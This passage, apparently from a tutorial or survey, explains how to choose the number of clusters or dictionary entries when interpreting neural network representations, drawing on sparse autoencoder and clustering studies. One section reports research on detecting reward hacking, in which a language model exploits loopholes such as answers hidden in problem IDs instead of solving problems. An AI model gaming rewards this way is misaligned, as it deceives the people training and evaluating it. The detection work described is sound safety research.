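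$$d=a+\big[P(B\mid A)-P(B\mid \text{not }A)\big]\,b .$$

If B is equally common with and without A, the bracket is zero and the entry is just $a$. But suppose A is "checks a result" and B is "expresses doubt", and B is present in 60% of sentences with A and 10% of the others. The best entry is then $a+0.5\,b$. It is active on every sentence that checks a result, and it adds half of the doubt direction even when the sentence expresses no doubt. With a second entry for B, the first would not need to include any of $b$.

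In 2025, David Chanin, Tomáš Dulka and Adrià Garriga-Alonso named this effect feature hedging. They found that it occurs when a dictionary has fewer entries than there are features and the features are correlated, and that it gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower. Enlarging the dictionary is the obvious remedy for hedging, but it leaves more room for splitting and absorption. (One response is to nest small dictionaries inside large ones, which belongs to the next section.)

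### Looking for a dictionary size that is right for every purpose

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal the model's true features. Leask and colleagues tested this by asking whether dictionaries contain what they call canonical units, which must be unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

To test completeness, the researchers took an entry from a larger dictionary and added it to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the entry captured something the smaller dictionary had missed. If it got worse, the entry repeated something already there, which was then counted twice. Entries that improved the reconstruction usually pointed in a direction unlike any in the smaller dictionary, so the researchers could sort entries quickly by similarity of direction.

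Of the 1,536 entries in their second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of these was for the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's error was 0.77 higher than the larger one's when this entry was active and 0.48 higher when it was inactive. The smaller dictionary left out part of the information, rather than only describing "make sure" in broader terms.

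The larger entries weren't indivisible either. Leask and colleagues illustrate the reason with coloured shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six entries, two of which are active for each object. With nine entries, it can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although they contain no more information than the six.

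To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second sparse autoencoder, with 2,304 entries, on the 49,152 entries of a large dictionary. It rewrote each original entry as a sum of about four parts. For example, the parts of an "Einstein" entry included science, famous people and German. In a test on 1,000 entries, a language model that saw only the descriptions of the parts picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

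The test was fairly easy, because the four wrong answers were random entries that would rarely have anything to do with Germany or science. The parts also explained only 55% of the variation in the original entries, so much of "Einstein" may not be a combination of anything in the smaller set. Still, the result shows that many entries in a large dictionary can be split into meaningful pieces. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of size is subjective and suggest trying several sizes to see which works best for the task, but they don't offer a rule for finding that size.

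### Where dictionary size stops behaving like K

The coloured shapes also show the limits of comparing dictionary size with K. A clustering needs nine clusters to tell the objects apart, while a dictionary can do it with six entries. With ten independent yes-or-no properties, a clustering needs 1,024 clusters and a dictionary can use ten entries. A dictionary of 50 entries can therefore divide an agent's behaviour far more finely than a clustering with K = 50.

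Most of the scores in earlier sections don't carry over directly either. Homogeneity and completeness assume that each state has one behaviour and one cluster, but an average GPT-2 token activates 35 or more entries. Two active entries don't amount to a mixed cluster, because the reader can see both labels. We also can't count self-transitions when some entries stay active from one token to the next and others don't. We can force a partition by assigning each state to its strongest entry, but this loses the overlap that made the dictionary attractive.

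Small dictionaries also fail differently from clusterings with a small K. K-means assigns every state to a cluster, so a rare behaviour gets grouped with other behaviours. A small dictionary can lack a feature for the rare behaviour and leave it in the reconstruction error, where it is easy to miss. Researchers who compare dictionary sizes therefore need to report reconstruction error as well as label quality.

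### Five to fifteen kinds of reasoning step

Most dictionaries for language models have thousands of entries. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, deliberately used between 5 and 50. They studied thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and wanted a short list of the kinds of step that the models take. Their procedure was close to clustering:

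1. Let the model reason about exam questions from many subjects.
2. Average the representations of the tokens in each sentence, so that each sentence becomes one point.
3. Train a TopK sparse autoencoder on the sentences, with only a few entries active at a time.
4. For each entry, show another language model 100 sentences that activate it most strongly and 100 random ones from the same group, and ask for a title and a description.

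They describe the dictionary size as the number of distinct reasoning mechanisms they expect a model to use, so it is a hypothesis about the model as well as a setting. They kept it small so that the entries would capture broad differences in reasoning rather than incidental details of wording.

To compare sizes, they averaged three scores, all of which rely on a language model as judge:

- consistency: how well the judge can tell, from the title and description, which sentences belong to a category;
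- completeness: how confident the judge is when placing sentences in their assigned categories (unlike the completeness defined earlier, which measures fragmentation);
- independence: the share of pairs of categories that the judge considers clearly different in meaning.

They computed the average for nine models, six layers per model and ten list sizes from 5 to 50 categories, or 540 combinations. The average rose with the number of categories, so they looked for an elbow and found one between 10 and 20 categories for the models as a whole. The elbow could come earlier for individual models, and the final lists had between 5 and 15 categories.

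This comparison is more systematic than the one on Jumper, and it scores the descriptions themselves. But the scores hardly fall when good categories are split unnecessarily. Suppose 15 good categories each split into two halves that nobody can tell apart. Only 15 of the 435 pairs among the 30 new categories would be indistinguishable, so independence would still be 97%. Consistency would probably fall little as well, because only about one in 29 sentences from outside a category would come from its matching half. The average could therefore keep rising long after the categories had stopped being distinct, which may be part of the reason for the elbow rule.

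The elbow has the weaknesses that Schubert described. Venhoff and colleagues also rescaled each model's scores to run from its worst combination to its best, which makes the models easier to compare but hides how much the scores improve from 15 categories to 20. The choice of 5 to 15 categories looks reasonable, but 20 or 25 might have been about as good.

Venhoff and colleagues have stronger evidence that the categories aren't arbitrary. For one 7-billion-parameter model, 14 of the 15 categories matched a label that a person had written. When they retrained the 15-entry dictionary five times with different random seeds, an average of 93% of entries matched between any two runs. Earlier researchers had found about 30% for large dictionaries. Venhoff and colleagues ran the test only at size 15, so we can't tell from it whether 10 or 30 entries would have been less stable.

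The categories were also useful for changing a model's behavior. The researchers took a base model, which hasn't been trained to reason at length, and learned a direction for each category that pushes the model toward that kind of step. They used the thinking model's dictionary to choose which direction to apply and when. On two pairs of models, this closed about 77% of the gap in accuracy between the base model and the thinking model. Choosing a category at random at each point closed only 20 to 28%, so the categories distinguish steps that matter for solving problems. But the researchers didn't repeat the experiment with finer or coarser lists of categories.

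Other studies of reasoning treat dictionary size differently. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) treats every dictionary entry as the direction of one basic reasoning behaviour, so the method can find at most as many behaviours as there are entries. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses 65,536 entries, more than 4,000 times as many as the longest list Venhoff and colleagues chose. That is too many descriptions to read as an overview of how a model reasons, but a researcher looking for one narrow feature might need them.

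The categories also depend on which tasks were recorded. Venhoff and colleagues note that theirs lean toward mathematics and often include one for numerical computation, even though the questions came from many subjects. An agent that searches the web or runs code would presumably take additional kinds of steps, such as reading a tool's output or recovering from an error, and 15 categories might not cover them.

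### Two groups of answers that became three

In some studies, the research question seems to determine the number of clusters, K. For example, it suggests two clusters in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, where Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) wanted to separate answers in which a language model had solved a problem from those in which it had exploited a loophole, such as a correct answer hidden in the problem's ID number.

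They computed a gradient for each answer and clustered these gradients rather than activations. An answer's gradient describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely. They compressed each gradient to 1,024 numbers, ran k-means with K = 2, and had a stronger language model inspect 16 answers from each cluster to decide which cluster contained the exploits.

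Wang and colleagues compared several algorithms and cluster counts on mathematics problems at an early point in training. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the method finds most of the exploits and raises few false alarms:

| Algorithm | K | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of bell-shaped clouds | 4 | 0.76 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 4 | 0.75 |
| K-means | 2 | 0.75 |
| K-means | 3 | 0.72 |
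| K-means | 4 | 0.63 |
| HDBSCAN | set by the algorithm | 0.57 |

They call the differences modest, which is fair for the top three rows. (Their text gives two clusters for the best mixture, but their table gives four.) But within k-means, going from two clusters to four lowered the score by 0.12. This is a little surprising, because extra clusters should do no harm if each gets the right label and clusters with the same label are counted together. Either the new borders mixed exploits with honest answers, or some clusters got the wrong label. Hierarchical clustering did well with four, so the number of clusters alone doesn't explain the drop.

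Even two clusters didn't work equally well throughout training. On a set of logic puzzles, t-SNE maps showed roughly two groups of answers after 10 training steps and three after 25. Over the same period, the F1 score with K = 2 fell from 0.83 to 0.77. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the third group, which two clusters can't represent.

That may be right, but visible groups on a t-SNE map are weak evidence, and an imbalance between exploits and honest answers could also explain the fall in the score. Exploits became more common during training and made up 78% of the answers to the puzzles by step 30. K-means tends to split a large group in two before it isolates a small one, and the researchers attribute a similar fall on the mathematics problems to such an imbalance. They could test this explanation by clustering equal numbers of exploits and honest answers from step 25. If the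 score recovered with K = 2, the imbalance would be the more likely cause.

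## Is one number enough?

Two clusters are a reasonable start for someone who wants to separate a model's exploits from its honest answers, but finding out which loopholes the model exploits takes more clusters, even for the same set of answers. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argue in *Clustering* that nobody can judge a clustering without knowing why the user is clustering the data and what they will do with the result. They want researchers to study clustering in the context of its use, rather than as a mathematical problem independent of any application.

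### Three right answers for the same data

*What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) gives an example with five bell-shaped clouds of points. Two of the clouds share a centre, so the density has only four peaks. Two of those peaks have just a shallow dip between them, which leaves three clearly separate dense regions. The number of clusters is five, four or three, depending on whether a cluster means a cloud, a peak or a dense region. More data wouldn't help decide between these counts, because the exact distribution is already known. K-means with K = 5 divides the points differently again, in a way that looks odd but is correct for someone who wants five centres that represent the points as closely as possible.

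Hennig lists 13 properties that people may want from clusters, and some of them conflict. For example, a dense region can be long, so keeping it whole may put distant points in the same cluster. In a recording of play, someone who wants to show the average frame of each cluster needs the points in a cluster to be close together, or the average will be blurred. Someone who wants to count how often the agent starts a new activity would rather keep a long walk in one cluster.

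Some values of K are still better than others. Some data have well-separated groups, like the six points at 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13, and it's hard to think of a purpose for which 3 belongs with 11. Hennig accepts that if the data contain a real grouping, a clustering that reflects it will serve many practical aims well. The purpose then mainly determines whether to divide the groups further.

A researcher also has to state the purpose before seeing the result. Almost any K suits some purpose, so someone who picks K first can usually justify it afterwards. Stating the purpose in advance is difficult in practice. Hennig has often advised researchers who realized only after seeing their clusters that they had asked for the wrong thing, for instance because small clusters were useless to them. He thinks they may then change their criteria, but will normally have to confirm the result on new or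 held-out data.

### Several groupings that fit perfectly

Even a precise purpose can leave more than one correct clustering. Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start with a mixture of recordings from several agents and try to group them by the policy that produced them. They assume that each policy always chooses the same action in the same state. Two recordings with different actions in the same state must then come from different policies, which turns the task into a graph-colouring problem:

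1. Draw a dot for each recording.
2. Draw a line between two dots if their recordings show different actions in the same state.
3. Colour the dots with K colours so that no line connects two dots of the same colour.

Each colour is a cluster of recordings that a single policy could have produced. Hu and colleagues also show that any graph can arise this way. For each line, they pick a state that neither recording contains yet and give the two recordings different actions there. Clustering by policy is therefore at least as hard as graph colouring, and with three or more colours nobody knows a method that is fast on every graph.

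Their smallest example has two states, X and Y, and two actions, which we can call left and right. Each recording lasts one step, so there are four possible recordings. Only X-left and X-right conflict, and Y-left and Y-right. Two colours are enough, but there are two ways to use them:

| Grouping | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | X-left, Y-left | X-right, Y-right |
| B | X-left, Y-right | X-right, Y-left |

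In grouping A, one agent always goes left and the other always goes right. In grouping B, each agent's direction depends on the state. Both groupings fit the recordings perfectly. If all four recordings are equally common, knowing a recording's cluster in A gives no information about its cluster in B.

The graph doesn't determine K either. Splitting a colour in two never creates a conflict, so if one number of colours works, any larger number up to the number of recordings also works. Here, K = 2, 3 and 4 are all valid.

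Hu and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a grid game. Four numbered balls lay in random order at four fixed places, and each of four agents always fetched the ball with its own number. The researchers' network almost always grouped the recordings by the place the agent went to instead of the ball's number. Both groupings have four clusters and explain the recordings equally well, but a policy of going to a fixed place is easier to learn. The network produced the intended grouping, by ball number, only when its starting clusters had a normalised mutual information above 0.6 with that grouping.

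The problem doesn't arise everywhere. The main experiments didn't include this version of the game, and in six of their eight tasks both of the researchers' methods recovered the original policies well, with scores of at least 0.87. The colouring argument also requires states to recur exactly. In a game with continuous positions and speeds, two recordings may never share a state, in which case there are no lines and even K = 1 fits.

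### A good K for learning can be too large to read

Bhaumik, dos Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Validation Indices as Self-Supervised Objectives for Text Representation Learning*, use clusters to improve BERT's representations of documents. They group about 18,800 newsgroup posts with k-means and then adjust BERT so that posts lie closer to their own cluster's centre than to the next nearest one. The training loss is a simplified silhouette with a target of 0.5. They don't aim for 1, because reaching it would shrink every cluster to a point. After 20 rounds, they freeze BERT and train a simple classifier on its representations of other texts. They chose K separately for each task, by the accuracy of this classifier on validation data:

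| Task | Classes | Best K | Clusters per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of question | 6 | 150 | 25 |
| Web snippets | 8 | 120 | 15 |
| Programming questions | 20 | 200 | 10 |

The best K was at least ten times the number of classes, but this ratio means little because K varied much less than the number of classes did. The clusters also consist of posts from 20 newsgroups, not texts from the three tasks, and K was 6 to 10 times the number of newsgroups.

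Bhaumik and colleagues describe the effects of a wrong K in terms that resemble mixing and fragmentation. With too few clusters, training pulls unrelated topics toward the same centre. With too many, the nearest other centre belongs to a near-duplicate of the post's own cluster, so moving away from it achieves nothing useful. But accuracy kept improving far beyond the number of clusters that anyone would want to describe. (The peaks are broad and each point on the curves comes from one training run, so the evidence supports a K of roughly 100 to 200 rather than exactly 150.)

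An agent's codebook is used in training and also has to make sense to a reader. These roles didn't conflict in Jumper, because the agents played about equally well with every tested value of K. If a larger codebook did help an agent learn, a researcher could train with 150 entries and then group them into a few broader clusters for interpretation.

### A small tree for a jumping game

Instead of cutting a Ward tree once, a researcher can keep two or three of its levels. Suppose we record 100 states from a jumping game, and each behaviour occupies one position on a line:

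- walk: 50 states at 0;
- jump to a higher ledge: 24 states at 10;
- jump to a lower ledge: 24 states at 14;
- touch the target: 2 states at 26.

By the formula for Ward's rule, merging the two kinds of jump costs 192. Adding the target states to the jumps costs another 376, and the final merge with walking costs 3,944. The height of the cut then determines the clusters:

| Height of the cut | K | Clusters |
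|---|---|---|
| 376 to 3,944 | 2 | walk / jump or touch the target |
| 192 to 376 | 3 | walk / jump / touch the target |
| below 192 | 4 | walk / jump to a higher ledge / jump to a lower ledge / touch the target |

Someone who wants to know how much time the agent spends jumping can use three clusters. To find out whether it prefers higher ledges, they can split only the "jump" cluster into its subclusters. The two answers will be consistent, because every state in either subcluster is also in "jump".

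However, the tree doesn't always contain the broad cluster a person would want. If the target states lie at 20 instead of 26, merging them with the jumps to a lower ledge has a penalty of only 66, so this happens before the two kinds of jump merge. No level of the tree then has a cluster with both kinds of jump and nothing else. Keeping more levels doesn't fix this, since a wrong merge low in the tree remains at every level above it.

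### Reading both levels from HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN also builds a tree, but its usual output is a flat list with either "jump" or its two subtypes. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017) defines the stability score that HDBSCAN uses to choose between them. Write $\lambda$ for 1 divided by the distance threshold, so that $\lambda$ grows as the threshold falls. The stability of cluster $C$ is

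$$S(C)=\sum_{x\in C}\big(\lambda_{\text{leave}}(x)-\lambda_{\text{start}}(C)\big),$$

where $\lambda_{\text{start}}(C)$ is the value at which the cluster appears and $\lambda_{\text{leave}}(x)$ the value at which point $x$ drops out or the cluster splits. HDBSCAN keeps a parent cluster if its stability exceeds the total for its children.

In the jumping game, the 48 jumps separate from walking at a distance of 10, where $\lambda=0.1$, and split into two kinds at a distance of 4, where $\lambda=0.25$. "Jump" therefore scores 48 × 0.15 = 7.2. If both kinds of jump break up at a distance of 2, their combined score is 48 × 0.25 = 12, and HDBSCAN returns the two subtypes. If they break up at a distance of 3, their combined score is only 4, and HDBSCAN returns "jump". A small change in how tightly the states cluster can change the level of detail in the output, but the tree contains both levels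 in either case. Someone who needs both levels should save the tree as well as the list.

The Python version can also return all the leaves, the clusters at the ends of the branches. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) notes that this produces very fine clusters. *Significance Mode Analysis (SigMA) for hierarchical structures* (2022), which is about finding groups of stars, warns that the leaves are not guaranteed to be stable and can easily result from random variations in density.

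### Tracing clusters as K grows

K-means doesn't produce a tree, because a cluster at K = 4 may combine parts of several clusters at K = 3. Zappia and Oshlack (2018), in *Clustering trees*, present a diagram that makes this visible, and a program called clustree for drawing it. Each row of the diagram shows the clusters for one value of K, and arrows connect clusters in neighbouring rows that share points. For an arrow from cluster $A$ to cluster $B$ in the next row, the in-proportion is

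$$\frac{\text{number of points in both }A\text{ and }B}{\text{number of points in }B}.$$

A value of 1 means that all of $B$ came from $A$. Low values mean that $B$ took its points from several clusters.

When k-means divides the eight points from earlier (0, 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 and 11) into two clusters, it cuts the middle behaviour in half. With three clusters, the middle one takes two points from each of the old clusters, so both arrows into it have an in-proportion of 0.5, which shows that the border at K = 2 ran through a group. Going from three clusters to four, every arrow has an in-proportion of 1, although this step only splits the middle behaviour again. In-proportions of 1 therefore do not prove that a person could tell the two parts of a split cluster apart.

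Zappia and Oshlack tested the diagram on simulated data with K from 1 to 8. When the data were uniform noise or a single cloud of points, new clusters formed from several old ones and many points switched branches. With two, three or four clouds, clear branches appeared, and the low in-proportions were mostly confined to parts of the diagram. They also tested it on measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. One branch stayed the same at every K from 2 to 5, and the other split cleanly at K = 3. At K = 4 and 5, some clusters had several parents.

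The diagram can also mislead if it skips values of K. On the evenly filled line, going from two clusters to three gives the middle cluster two parents, which correctly suggests a lack of structure. But if the diagram shows only K = 2, 4 and 8, each segment splits exactly in half and every in-proportion is 1, so featureless data look like a perfect hierarchy. Since a smooth stretch of play resembles this line, a researcher should include every K in the range. It's also pointless to draw the diagram from a Ward tree, because its levels are nested by construction.

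Researchers who study cells use clustree widely, and they often have outside evidence about what a split means. In a set of 2,700 blood cells, a moderately fine clustering keeps two kinds of T cell together, and a slightly finer one separates them. The activity of a known gene differs between the two groups, which supports the finer split. *Single‐Cell Mapping Identifies Aging‐Associated Neutrophil Remodeling Across Multiple Organs* likewise combined the diagram with marker genes and biological interpretability to settle on one level. Zappia and Oshlack don't claim that the diagram can choose K by itself. For an agent, game variables could provide the outside evidence. For example, colouring each cluster by the height of the next ledge would show whether a split of "jump" separates higher ledges from lower ones.

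### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder can also learn several levels at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put small dictionaries inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. In their largest experiment, the first 2,048 entries form the smallest dictionary, the first 6,144 the next, and so on up to 65,536. Training minimises the sum of all the reconstruction errors,

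$$\sum_{m}\ \lVert x-\hat x_m\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ entries only. (The full loss also includes an auxiliary term that standard sparse autoencoders use.)

This counteracts absorption, in which a general entry is inactive whenever a more specific one covers the case. Suppose "jump" has direction $j$ and "toward a higher ledge" has direction $h$, both of length 1 and at right angles. A jump to a higher ledge is then $j+h$. An ordinary dictionary can represent it with a single entry for $j+h$ and leave the "jump" entry inactive. Now suppose a small inner dictionary contains only the "jump" entry. If that entry is inactive, the inner reconstruction misses everything, and its squared error is $\lVert j+h\rVert^2=2$. If it is active, only $h$ is missing and the error is 1. Training therefore favors keeping "jump" active on every jump, as long as the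 reduction in error outweighs the penalty for using one more entry.

Bussmann and colleagues compared such a dictionary for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 with a standard one, both with an average of 40 active entries:

| Measure | Nested | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Entries needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variation in the representations explained | 70% | 72% |

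The nested version is slightly less accurate at reconstruction and took about 50% longer to train. A language model could describe its entries about as easily as the standard ones, so the improvement is mainly that its broad entries don't have gaps. For example, in a smaller model trained on children's stories, a standard dictionary's entry for female words stopped responding to "Lily" as the dictionary grew. The nested dictionary had a general entry that still covered the name, and a separate one for "Lily".

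The researcher still chooses the sizes of the inner dictionaries, and 2,048 entries is already too many for an overview of an agent. Inner sizes of 8, 32 and 128 might suit a simple game better, but a very small inner dictionary may blend correlated features, as small dictionaries generally do. Training also doesn't record which specific entry belongs under which general one, so the result isn't a tree. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

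### What the extra levels cost

A tree that splits in two at every branch and ends in 12 clusters has 23 nodes. Describing all of them takes nearly twice as much work as describing a flat list of 12, and the person doing it must also check that each broad description fits everything below it. The finest splits are also based on the fewest states and are the most likely to be noise. Suppose all 11 splits in the tree are arbitrary, and a viewer has an independent 10% chance of seeing a difference that seems meaningful in each one. The chance that at least one split gets a convincing label is then $1-0.9^{11}$, or about 69%.

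A researcher can limit both problems by deciding in advance which branches the question requires. To study which ledges an agent chooses, they could describe the three broad behaviours of walking, jumping and touching the target, and then describe only the finer clusters within "jump". That takes five descriptions, however many finer clusters the rest of the tree contains.

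## How can a chosen number be validated?

However K was chosen, the clusters should be tested in ways that they could fail. It makes sense to run automated tests before those that need human viewers, since there's no point in paying people to describe clusters that disappear when the algorithm is run again.

### Is there anything to find?

K-means returns K clusters for any data, so a researcher should first run it on an artificial recording that has no behaviours in it. This recording should drift as smoothly as the real one, because the gap statistic's usual reference, random points in a box, is too easy to beat. James Theiler and colleagues described a way to make such recordings in 1992, for time series in general:

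1. Take the representations from one episode, in order.
2. Treat each number in the representation as a curve over time, and write the curve as a sum of waves with different frequencies.
3. Shift each wave by a random amount, using the same shift for every curve.
4. Add the waves up again.

Each artificial recording covers about the same range at about the same pace as the real one, but no longer lingers where the agent lingered. The researcher makes, for example, 99 of these recordings and puts each through the full procedure, including any t-SNE or UMAP step, because a projection can create separate groups of points by itself. If the real recording scores higher than all 99, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a recording no different in kind from the artificial ones would score highest of the 100 only 1% of the time. A researcher who tried every K from 2 to 20 and kept the best score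 has to do the same with each artificial recording, or the comparison favours the real one.

Passing the test shows that the states bunch together more than they would under smooth drift. There could still be three groups or thirty, so the test can reject a clustering but can't determine the number of clusters.

A second baseline is an untrained network with the same design. If its clusters are as good as the trained agent's, the trained agent's clusters probably come from the frames rather than from anything it learned. Zhang and colleagues compared trained agents with untrained ones, but each agent recorded its own play, so the frames differed as well as the networks. Showing both networks the same frames would separate the effect of training from the effect of the frames.

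### Do the same clusters come back?

Tibshirani and Walther proposed prediction strength in 2005 as a test of whether clusters recur in new data. It works like this:

1. Split the data into a training half and a test half.
2. Cluster each half separately into K clusters.
3. Assign every test point to the nearest training centre as well.
4. For each test cluster, work out how many of its pairs of points also share a training centre.

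The score is the share of pairs in the worst cluster. If test cluster $A_j$ has $n_j$ points and $t(i)$ is the training centre nearest to point $i$,

$$\text{ps}(K)=\min_j\ \frac{\#\{(i,i')\in A_j:\ i\neq i',\ t(i)=t(i')\}}{n_j(n_j-1)} .$$

Tibshirani and Walther suggest taking the largest K that scores above roughly 0.8 to 0.9. Because the score is the minimum across clusters, one unreliable cluster lowers it even when the others are reliable. An agent's data should be split by episode rather than by frame. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so if they are split at random, the test half is almost a copy of the training half and any clustering looks stable.

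In 2006, Shai Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dávid Pál proved that, with enough data, stability depends on whether the clustering objective has a single best solution. This is a serious objection to using stability to validate K, because the algorithm keeps finding a single best solution whether or not K is right. If symmetry creates several equally good solutions, small differences between samples determine which one the algorithm finds.

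A stability test can reject a wrong number of clusters in one dataset and miss it in another. For example, when the data are split equally among three stretches of a line, from 0 to 1, 5 to 6 and 10 to 11, k-means with K = 2 can merge the middle stretch with either neighbour for the same error. The result therefore changes from sample to sample, and the test correctly rejects K = 2. If the last stretch instead runs from 12 to 13, merging the first two gives a clearly lower error. Every large sample then gives the same grouping, so K = 2 looks perfectly stable even though there are still three groups.

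The evenly filled line from earlier sections is a worse case because it has no groups. With K = 2, k-means always cuts it near the middle. With 1,000 points in each half of the data, the cuts from the two halves differ by about 1% of the line's length, and prediction strength is about 0.96. With K = 10 and the same amount of data, the middle borders typically differ by more than half a cluster's length, so K = 10 fails. It would pass with a million points in each half, so in this case passing the threshold depends mostly on how long the researcher recorded.

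So a stability test gives good reason to distrust an unstable clustering but only weak support for a stable one. Running the same test on the smooth artificial recordings helps, because if a K is just as stable on them, its stability is not evidence for that K.

The easiest check is to change the clustering algorithm's random seed, and the most demanding is to retrain the agent. A researcher can compare two agents by giving both the same frames, clustering each agent's representations separately, and computing the adjusted mutual information between the two sets of cluster assignments. The cluster indices don't have to match, because the score depends only on which frames are grouped together.

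Zhang and colleagues trained three agents per game, each with a different random seed, to compare game scores. They could also have used these agents to check whether the same clusters form each time, but they don't report doing so.

Networks trained on photographs give some idea of how closely the clusters from two copies of an agent might match. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, examined two networks that had learned from unlabelled images by different methods, with 3,000 clusters each. On a chance-adjusted scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two clusterings scored 0.44 against each other, and 0.41 and 0.37 against human-assigned categories. The networks agreed with each other slightly more than with people, but many clusters in one had no counterpart in the other. Two copies of one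 agent should agree more closely, but may not agree completely.

### Testing descriptions on new examples

A person who has looked at ten clips from a cluster can nearly always describe them, but the description may fit a coincidence in those clips, such as a shared background. To guard against this, one group of people can write descriptions from half of the recorded levels, and a different group can test them on the other half.

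Laina and colleagues used a forced-choice test. A participant sees ten images from a cluster and two new ones, only one of which belongs to it, and picks the one that fits. This measures whether people can learn the cluster from examples. In a second version, a short description replaces the ten images, which measures whether people can recognize the cluster from the description alone. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both. Participants could do only one description test per cluster per day, so that they wouldn't learn the cluster from the test images.

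The researchers ran about 12,000 such tests with 25,829 participants. They included 20 ordinary image categories as a check, and people chose correctly 99% of the time when shown examples and 96% when given the category's name. They grouped the results for the networks' clusters by how well each cluster matched a single human category. When the wrong answer was a random image, people did well even on clusters that matched no category well. Accuracy was at least 96% above the middle of the matching scale, and fell to 72% for one network and 90% for the other in the worst-matching group.

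Descriptions were sometimes more useful than examples, giving 84% in the group where examples gave 72%. Many of the clusters in that group contained blurry or grainy photographs, and the description "low quality photo" conveys that faster than ten pictures of unrelated things.

Choosing between two images is an easy test. Laina and colleagues also used the descriptions as search terms and passed the images they found to one of the networks. Only 18% of the images found with human-written descriptions were assigned to the right cluster out of 3,000, and for 34% the right cluster was among the network's top five. Images from a search engine may look different from those the network was trained on, which would lower both numbers. The descriptions were specific enough to rule out a random image but usually not to identify the cluster. An equivalent test for an agent would be to ask someone to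 find new clips that fit "prepares to jump to a higher ledge" and count how many the agent assigns to the cluster with that description.

### Finding the intruder

The intruder test comes from topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into K topics. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) showed people six words and asked them to pick the one that didn't belong. The six were a topic's five most probable words and one word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. If the five belong together, the sixth should stand out, as "apple" does among farm animals. Eight people did each test. For one topic about legislation, seven of them picked "taxis", which was one of the topic's own top five words, instead of the planted word.

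For an agent, a viewer watches six clips in random order, five from one cluster and one from another, and picks the odd one out. Guessing would be right 1 time in 6. The viewer needs no description of the clusters and no knowledge of the method, so the test doesn't depend on how well anyone can put a cluster into words.

It is less sensitive to mixed clusters than it seems. Suppose a cluster holds two behaviours in equal amounts and the intruder shows a third. The five clips will often be three of one kind and two of the other, and the intruder is still the only clip of its kind. Viewers go wrong only when the split is four to one, which leaves two loners to choose between. If viewers recognise every behaviour and guess between loners, the results are as follows:

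| Equally common behaviours in the cluster | Intruder found | Random pairs of clips that match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 84% | 50% |
| 3 | 59% | 33% |
| 4 | 46% | 25% |

A cluster with two meanings, like cluster 2 in Ninja, could therefore score 84% and seem to have only one. A cluster with four meanings would still score well above chance, so "better than chance" is too low a standard. The last column suggests a more sensitive test for mixed meanings, in which viewers see two clips from the same cluster and judge whether the agent is doing the same thing in both. The researcher has to include pairs from different clusters too, or viewers will learn to answer yes every time. The drawback is that each viewer decides how alike two clips must be to count as the same, whereas in the intruder test viewers only pick the clip least like the rest.

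Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to newspaper and encyclopedia articles, using 50, 100 and 150 topics. As the number of topics (K) grew, the models generally gave higher probability to words in unseen documents, which is a statistical measure of fit. But the models that fitted better tended to do worse with human judges, and the researchers suggest that finer topics are less useful to people. This is only moderate evidence about K, because the pattern combines differences between kinds of model with differences in K. For one of the three models, pLSI, they do report that people found the intruder less often as K grew.

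Their best-fitting model may have scored poorly for another reason: it tends to find topics that resemble each other, and an intruder from a similar topic is hard to spot. The same would happen if an agent's representations were divided into too many clusters. The five clips could all show one behaviour, and the intruder could show it too if that behaviour had been split across two clusters. A researcher who draws intruders at random from all clusters therefore can't tell whether a low score means that a cluster mixes behaviours or that one behaviour has been split. It is better to draw intruders from distant clusters and test neighbouring clusters separately.

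### Telling neighbouring clusters apart

Laina and colleagues' forced-choice task can test for fragmentation if the wrong answer comes from the nearest cluster instead of a random one. With this change, accuracy dropped to 55–75%, even for clusters that matched a human category almost perfectly. Participants also agreed with each other much less, as one would expect if many were guessing. Laina and colleagues think 3,000 clusters probably over-fragment images from only 1,000 categories.

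If people either see the difference or guess, an accuracy of $a$ means that they saw it in a share $2a-1$ of the tests. Accuracies of 55% to 75% then mean that they saw it in 10% to 50% of the tests. So people could see some of the splits, such as indoor and beach volleyball or close-up and full-body pictures of snow leopards, but they usually had to guess.

For an agent, this test could check the claim that Jumper's 12 clusters were too fragmented. The test can err in both directions. Viewers may tell two clusters apart by the scenery even though the agent does the same thing in both. They may also fail to tell two clusters apart because the difference doesn't show in a clip, such as a difference in the network's reward prediction.

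### Letting a language model judge

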